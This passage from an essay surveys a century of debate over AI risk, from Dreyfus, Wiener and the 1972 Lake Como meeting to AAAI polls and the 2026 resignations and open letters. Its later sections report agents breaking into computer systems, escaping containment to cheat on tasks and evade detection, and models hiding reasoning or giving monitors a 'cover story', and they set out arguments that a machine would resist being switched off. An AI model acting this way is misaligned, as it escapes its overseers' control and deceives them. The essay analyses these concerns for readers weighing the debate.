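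The critics were less accurate when they explained what known methods lacked. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by what Dreyfus called counting out, or checking possible moves one by one, at about 200 million positions a second. The exponential growth in possible lines of play was therefore not the barrier he had thought. Go was harder for computers, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of its leading players by using neural networks to pick out promising moves and a search to test them. This resembles Dreyfus's distinction between zeroing in and counting out, but digital computers did both.

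Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, had come closer to the solution. They wrote that pattern-recognition programs would stay limited until they could find their own features, the details that distinguish one letter or face from another, instead of getting them from a programmer. Dreyfus thought even this too optimistic, because one program could already generate features and still fell far short of human perception. Deep learning is largely a way of finding features automatically, and it worked once researchers had enough data and computing power. By the 1990s neural networks were reading handwriting on bank checks.

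The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described AI as two rival schools, one built on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms apply mainly to the first school. The second produced networks in which no single unit has an easily described job. These are much like the networks Shannon had imagined, except that they are programs running on digital chips. They also contradicted Hubert Dreyfus's ranking of tasks. He had put ordinary language furthest out of reach, but chatbots could hold a conversation several years before AI could prove a famous conjecture.

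### Scaling and language models

The modern version of the argument concerns deep learning. Since about 2020, companies have improved their models largely by scaling, which means training bigger networks on more data with more computing power. Skeptics doubt that this will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed its members and other researchers for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were at universities and 19% were corporate researchers. The survey found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

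The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed that result to language models, though the question covered all current approaches. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* attributed the 76% to a survey of 475 researchers, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is therefore probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. The question also did not cover whether AGI would come by some other route. Stuart Russell, a panel member who thought the investment in scaling "misplaced", is also one of the best-known researchers warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

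Yann LeCun, who built some of the networks that read bank checks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has made the best-known case against language models in particular. He argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from their training text, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when someone drops a cup. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and use those predictions to plan.

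LeCun has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer permanently wrong, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for a thousand tokens and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors are permanent is doubtful, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

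### The results of 2026

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude shows how much depends on that assumption. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. By LeCun's formula, a model would almost never produce a correct text that long. But Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so a model working with it can discard a bad step and try another.

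The proof also contradicts what Dreyfus wrote about mathematics, since no one could have found it by calculating all the possibilities. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Dreyfus had recommended such partnerships, but he expected the person to supply the insight and the machine to work out the details.

The proof is less decisive against the 76% who doubted that scaling the methods of 2025 would be enough, because Claude may have improved through new methods as well as greater size. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would need symbolic techniques, which apply explicit logical rules, for at least half of the work. They can fairly point out that the proof relied on Lean, a symbolic program. However, Lean only checks the steps of a proof, which was never the hard part of proving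 the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof is least relevant to LeCun's claim about the physical world. Mathematics has an exact goal and a mechanical test of success, and most jobs have neither. AAAI's panel listed other weaknesses, including long-term planning, memory of past events and learning continuously from experience. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar environments suggest that some of these are shrinking too. Its score depended heavily on the software around the model, so skeptics and optimists can still disagree about whether that software is part of the "current approaches" or one of the new ideas the skeptics said were needed.

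## The view that it is too distant to plan for

Many researchers have accepted that machines may one day surpass people but have seen no reason to prepare for it yet. They doubt that anyone can do useful work on the dangers before knowing what the machines will be like. Their position differs from that of Lighthill and the other technical skeptics, who doubted that known methods would lead to general intelligence.

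The best argument for this view is that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works. An engineer worried about plane crashes in 1850 could not have written inspection rules for jet engines, and would have saved more lives by improving train brakes. People who are close to building a superintelligent machine will know much more about how it could fail, so a year of their work should achieve more than a year of work now. Supporters of this view also argue that present problems deserve more attention, because they already hurt people and researchers can check whether a solution works.

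Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in 2015. He said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives on Mars, and settlers would notice crowding long before it became a crisis. The comparison works only if people would notice dangerous AI as early. Stuart Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that the field was more like a project to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

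### Villa Serbelloni, 1972

From June 11 to 15, 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference center on Lake Como, Italy, to discuss how intelligent machines might threaten humanity. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives in New York and London. Donald Michie of Edinburgh had spent almost two years arranging it with the foundation, during which the meeting's title changed from the "social responsibility" of people working on machine intelligence to the "social implications" of their research.

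Six of the ten came from American universities and companies: John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, and Peter Will of IBM. Peter Landin came from Queen Mary College in London and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The only participant from outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie called a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came, but Green left her out of his account and William Olson, who ran the villa, counted her among the wives. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

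Michie had built the program around a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who did not attend. Gregory argued that an invention's important effects often have origins that nobody notices. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He hoped the history of engineering would help people spot such effects. But his example also supports the case for waiting, since few people planning a bus service would have considered its effect on housing and drainage.

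The group readily named dangers. According to Green's outline, people might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automated networks that ran cities might operate without regard for human values. The machines might serve as "aids for political megalomaniacs", or help a democratic government to watch, persuade and coerce its citizens. Countries might enter "international cut-throat competition". The participants could not agree on whether merging with intelligent machines in "mixed societies" would be good or bad for people.

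In his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) also suggested auditing computer programs, developing programs that could understand other programs, and having programs teach people to use intelligent systems. Green's outline added state monitoring of access to large databases. None of these measures would have restricted the participants' own research.

On the first and last days of the meeting, Michie handed out a questionnaire about when machines would reach adult human intelligence and whether they might take over. He later sent it to 67 computer scientists. The statement the group signed was much more reserved than its discussions. It acknowledged that computing and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but recommended no action because machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

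In *Nature*, Michie called the outline an early stage of a study that would take years, and he asked for £4,000 to continue it for two years with the same group. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others. Michie then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece, and invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, but he never found enough money or participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh.

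### Why the group put it off

Powell attributes to McCarthy the view that it was "too early to speculate". The phrase comes from a page in Margaret Boden's *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) where Boden also says that McCarthy refused to go to Lake Como. Powell rejects the claim that he refused, because the foundation's papers include McCarthy as an expert speaker. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of what McCarthy said, but he had set out his position in a letter to Michie on April 21, 1972.

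McCarthy wrote that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way. He estimated that this was five to five hundred years away, as he would again in 1977, because fundamental discoveries were still needed. He thought policy could wait because people who understood intelligence well enough to produce it would know far more about the consequences of each policy, and could also ask the machine. He doubted that the conference would be useful.

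McCarthy thought that people would learn how to control superintelligence as they learned how to build it, not that it was necessarily distant. That would follow if they worked out what intelligence is and programmed it, the approach he favored. He also described another approach, in which a system improves itself in ways nobody understands. He warned that a machine whose designer rewards it by pressing a button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. In 1972 he considered such efforts too primitive to be dangerous. Companies now train AI in much this way and only partly understand the results, which makes his reason for waiting much weaker. His plan to ask the machine for advice also assumes that people would already have reason to trust its answers.

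Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it to the researchers' fear for their funding and their faith that AI would solve the problems it created. That faith is well documented in McCarthy's case, and Green similarly proposed in his outline that computers could help to check new policies. But McCarthy also gave an ordinary reason for delay in his letter, which was that nobody yet knew how such a machine would work, and nothing in the letter suggests he was insincere.

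The evidence about funding is circumstantial. In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss only threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By the conference, the group was also considering benefits, and Green listed about as many benefits as risks. Lighthill was then reviewing British AI research, and Powell argues that Michie already knew the review would shift money away from his work. However, Lighthill dated his survey July 1972, a month after the conference. In February Michie was still trying to win him over, and wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Michie had good reason to worry about the review, but this does not show that he knew its result.

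The threat from Lighthill's review was also confined to Britain, and seven of the ten participants worked in other countries. Powell points out that government money for basic research was declining in America too, but cites no document in which an American participant gives this as a reason for delay. Michie, whose funding was most at risk, was the one who kept trying to continue the discussion. Powell says only that the review "might have influenced" Michie's priorities and that each participant's motives need further research. Concern about funding is a plausible reason for the change in Michie's program, but there is little evidence that it explains the joint statement.

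### The 2009 panel and the 2016 report

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of AAAI, asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the group's 25 members, who included Ng, Boden, Oren Etzioni and David Waltz. Etzioni later ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Waltz was one of the few people to have published a forecast in the 1980s. The group met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, to discuss how to continue that work safely.

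Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that their meeting resembled the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA only in its location and a general sense of social responsibility. The biologists had to respond urgently to a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's pace "somewhat disappointing". The panel was skeptical that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. It suggested explaining to the public why scientists thought such outcomes unlikely, and focusing on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". David McAllester, who chaired the group that discussed these questions, later said that many members had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within a few decades.

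Even so, the panel wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Another group on the panel recommended work on malicious software that could learn and reason about its victims, although the chairs knew of no one who had made any. The panel was evidently willing to prepare for a danger before there was evidence of it, and may have cared less about how far off the danger was than about whether anyone knew where to begin. Security researchers could start from existing viruses and methods of detecting intruders, but nobody had anything comparable for an intelligence explosion.

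About five years later, in the slides for a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that panel members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because computers were beginning to see and hear. Selman noted that the field had not anticipated the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This supports both sides of the debate over planning early, since progress came with less warning than the panel had assumed, but a detailed safety plan drawn up in 2009 might well have been for the wrong kind of machine. Selman added that researchers still did not agree on what to do.

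Horvitz later started the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which appoints a panel to assess the field every five years. The first panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), dealt with life in a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. Five of the panel's seventeen members, including Etzioni, had served on the 2009 panel, so the two panels' judgments were not independent.

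*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. Russell agreed that the threat was not imminent. But in an email quoted in *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a news article reposted by gotcha!, he objected that the report had implied there was no long-term risk by dismissing people with long-term concerns. The report's terms of reference ended at 2030 and gave it no basis for a conclusion about later decades. It treated economics as more urgent, saying it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth that AI would create.

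Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, still described general-purpose AI as science fiction two years later. The study's third panel finished its work in November 2026, four years before the end of the first panel's period. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among its conclusions that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The panel also concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel members' warning that their own work would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

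### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for relying on surveys, and presented his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent a single question in March to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honors for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

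Eighty fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he could count the 92.5% who chose more than 25 years or never as agreeing with him.

Etzioni also had a reason for not worrying that was unrelated to timing. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that dystopian fears confuse intelligence with autonomy. If that is correct, even a superintelligent machine would not pursue aims of its own. The poll did not ask the fellows about this view.

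The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so he was counted among the unconcerned. They wrote that Etzioni's figures would also support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Bostrom thought that earlier surveys had given too little weight to late dates.

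They compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but some of their evidence is weaker than they suggested. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the hundred replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "Inevitable" is also too strong a word for the view of people who only picked a date. The Rutherford story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but nine years passed between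 Szilard's idea and the first working reactor, and nobody could have designed a safe reactor before he had the idea.

In his November response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and said "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. He did not explain why a date more than 25 years away meant there was no threat.

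### From "more than 25 years" to "no action needed"

When to start preparing for superintelligence depends on how long the preparation will take. If superintelligence is forty years away and making it safe takes five years, the work can wait for thirty-five years, but if making it safe takes thirty, the work must begin within ten. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that work should begin anyway because research and international coordination would need several decades.

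The answer "more than 25 years" also groups people who expected superintelligence in 2042 with people who expected it in 2500. Etzioni did not ask how sure they were, so a fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years could reasonably have given the same answer as one who saw no chance. Few people would ignore a 40% chance of something that might be catastrophic.

Someone who wants to wait can answer that there will be warning signs. In 2020 Etzioni proposed watching for signs such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. This is a better policy than relying on a date, because people can know when to change their minds. It fails if preparing takes longer than the time between the signs and the danger. A participant in an online discussion, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, similarly objected that people who expect AGI to follow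 soon after the signs should start worrying well before the signs appear.

The argument from ignorance is harder to answer, and many researchers seem to have accepted it. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 63% of respondents to the 2016 round of ESPAI thought that work on Russell's problem, machines that pursue the wrong goals, was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI. But the question was about relative value, so a researcher who gave that answer could still have wanted a few people to study the problem.

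The strength of the argument depends on the kind of preparation. Tools for auditing the hand-written programs of 1972 would have been of little use for neural networks, and Powell notes that many of the harms the Serbelloni group listed came about through methods it had not considered. However, the group's members had foreseen systems that nobody could understand and competition between countries, even though they did not know how the machines would work. Governments could have discussed who should answer for such systems, or how to limit that competition, with the technical knowledge the group already had.

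## The view that it is dangerous and calls for preparation now

Others have argued that people can see the danger without knowing how the machines will work. Alan Turing gave an early version of this warning in 1951, before the field had a name, on a BBC radio program called *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he questioned the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". Once machines could think, he expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and at some stage "to take control". The passage now heads *Quotes*, a list published by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Turing himself was less urgent and did not say what anyone should do about the danger. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), an article about pundits who overstate the field's progress, quotes his opinion that the prospect was remote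 but "not astronomically remote".

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, treated the danger as an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) he wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the rules for victory left out something people cared about.

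Half a century later Nick Bostrom worked out the argument at book length in *Superintelligence*, where he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that even a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, makes the same point about goals in general, and PauseAI quotes him as saying that "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost all others. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies' AI agents had acted "in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions".

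### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has four premises: machines may surpass us, their goals may differ from ours, a mistake may be hard to correct, and preparation takes longer than the warning we are likely to get. Someone who gives each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all four about a 13% chance. Most people who accept the argument would consider a 13% chance of losing human control more than enough to act on. They therefore don't need to be confident of any single premise.

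In 1960 the usual objection to the idea that machines could exceed us was that a machine can only put out what people put into it. Wiener answered that some checkers programs reviewed their past games and changed how much weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. Today's skeptics are more likely to object that current methods will stall. Wiener's paper answers them too, because he argued that a machine can escape control without being better than people at everything. He thought the brain would long remain superior at some level, but that a fast machine could do damage before anyone understood what it was doing, much as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that the companies' internal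 models had yet to surpass people in virtually every field, though recent advances had shocked the researchers.

Oren Etzioni objects to the premise about goals, remarking that intelligence is not autonomy. Others have added that a machine intelligent enough to threaten people would also be intelligent enough to understand what they meant. Bostrom replies that understanding what people want does not give a machine the same goals. If Hinton is right about subgoals, a machine could also seek control without disliking anyone.

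Company executives object that, in their experience, more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be more severe when they don't (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much harm, total harm still rises tenfold. In the summer of 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into real computer systems, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection. These incidents are good evidence that training can produce behavior nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that models seek power over people, since an agent may cheat on a test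 only to get a good score.

The simplest objection to the premise about correcting mistakes is that people can switch the machine off, but they first have to know that something is wrong. Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. The master returns just in time, but if the boy had needed to look up the spell in the library, he might have drowned before finding it.

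A better objection is that engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from small failures. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, called the risk of losing control of current models "low". But people can learn only from failures they notice, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a "cover story". Bostrom had predicted that a machine might behave well while it was weak and misbehave once it was strong enough to get away with it. This prediction is hard to test, because anyone who accepts it can dismiss good behavior as a pretense. Researchers hope to address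 this by examining the computations inside a model as well as its actions.

One objection to preparing now is that nobody can prepare for a machine without knowing how it works. Russell replies with a thought experiment in which an alien civilization writes to say that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. He argues that people would not wait for the ships to appear before they started preparing. He is probably right, but they might still have no idea what to do in the meantime.

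The former journalist Dylan Matthews gives a more practical example in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He recalls meeting Chris Olah at a conference in 2015, when few people took the dangers seriously. Olah went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. This early work was useful, but Olah was studying a kind of network that already existed, so the example does not show that anyone could have done the same in 1972. Matthews also names people whose bets on AI paid off. He works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded research on AI risk. Twelve years after Bostrom's book, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for making a superintelligence safe. That suggests that preparation takes a long time, but a skeptic could equally conclude that starting early has not helped much.

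### From mailing lists to a respectable subject

In the 1990s most of the discussion took place among technology enthusiasts. The Extropians, whose mailing list began in 1991, hoped to overcome aging and other human limits. Bostrom wrote to the list, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who in 2000 helped to found an institute for building superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such a machine would be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute took up that problem instead, and Yudkowsky started another mailing list, SL4, where people argued about it. These origins did not help the subject's reputation. Even Matthews, who now defends this kind of speculation, cites the Extropians' forecasting record as an example of it "going badly wrong".

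Matthews's own change of mind shows how the stigma worked. After the 2015 conference he wrote an article for *Vox* worrying that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was being diverted to worrying about a technology that did not exist. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists do, and insurers would be preparing for it. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, a bias he thinks much of academia shares. The first reason is obviously flawed, because if everyone, including the people in respectable institutions, is waiting for those institutions to speak, their silence is weak evidence about the danger.

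It is hard to establish how much of the silence came from embarrassment. The members of the 2009 AAAI panel had considered the subject and found the warnings unconvincing, which is ordinary disagreement. Bengio, by contrast, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that he minimized his colleagues' arguments because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He may be too hard on his younger self, but few scientists publicly admit to motivated reasoning, and none of his incentives in 2026 required him to.

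### The open letters

The subject became easier to discuss after 2014, when Bostrom's book came out and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning with Russell. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had helped found, released an open letter asking for more research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. The signers included Hawking, Russell, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel. The letter made it respectable to work on safety, but not all the signers feared superintelligence. LeCun has never accepted that it is a serious threat, and Bengio, by his own account, was still playing down the danger at the time.

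The institute's next famous letter, in March 2023, demanded much more. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,000 experts had signed, including Bengio. Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Sam Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No leading company stopped, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

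In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of the three leading laboratories, also signed. The statement called for no specific action, so they could sign it without changing their plans. Their signatures still showed that concern about extinction was shared by people leading the field.

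In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than in either of its earlier letters. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did people with widely differing views, including Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign this one.

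In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The Straits Times reports that Amodei also signed. The signers wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but took no position on whether anyone should use them. The headline of ABC13 Houston's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), therefore overstates the request. Someone who expected a slowdown to be needed only later could still sign, because the request was only to prepare for one. In October, Hinton and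 Bengio joined 400 scientists who wanted an international AI regulator and public disclosure of security breaches (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

### The resignations of 2026 and the companies' replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, he thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's had, but were "locked in a race to get there first". He argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He did not call the safety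 work fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem for superintelligence. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% that the typical researcher gave for a similar outcome in a 2022 survey, but that question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's figure is more alarming. It is also his own judgment, and he published no calculation to support it. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the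 more concerned they are. He is well placed to know, though he cited no survey of his colleagues.

Skeptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon said that his warning was no "marketing stunt", and marketing poorly explains it, since he told the public not to trust either company just as both prepared to sell shares. That motive is harder to rule out for people who stayed at the companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, quotes a test proposed by the investor Azeem Azhar: whether Anthropic would list the risk in the filing for its share offering. Such a disclosure would be better evidence than a social media post, because a company can face lawsuits over a misleading filing.

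Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. On October 8 Bengio urged others who put safety first to leave as well. The danger is that the least worried people would be left in charge. Bengio acknowledges that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but thinks their efforts are not slowing the race enough to justify staying. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. LawZero draws on his proposal in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist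 AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) for AI that seeks to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could monitor AI agents.

The companies mostly accept that the danger is real but disagree about what to do. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. This reasoning could be right for one careful company and still lead to disaster if several follow it, since they cannot all be the most careful. Coxon concluded that only government intervention or a coordinated slowdown would be enough. OpenAI's leaders have moved toward a similar position. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and international coordination on the Sunday before Coxon resigned, and both Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council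 in September. Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his own, but he was not reassured. He recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous and the two companies employ thousands of people, so the article can't show how common these fears are. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow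 its releases. Some insiders favored keeping the best models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

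## The view that talk of superintelligence misdirects attention

Other critics think superintelligence gets too much attention, whether or not anyone can build it. They make three claims: that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, that it serves the companies selling AI, and that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, leaving people time to adapt. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. For example, a warning can help a company's sales and still be true, and slow adoption would not show that anyone is neglecting present harms.

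### Weizenbaum and the "artificial intelligentsia"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked his own field in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy.

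Weizenbaum concluded that his colleagues were wrong to argue about what computers could do. He thought there were tasks computers ought not to do, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them", including any work that depends on respect, understanding and love. According to Powell, Weizenbaum called the leading researchers the "artificial intelligentsia" and condemned them for failing to question their effect on humanity. In a 1972 paper, he had already complained that the typical essay on computers told readers to rely on computer scientists for protection.

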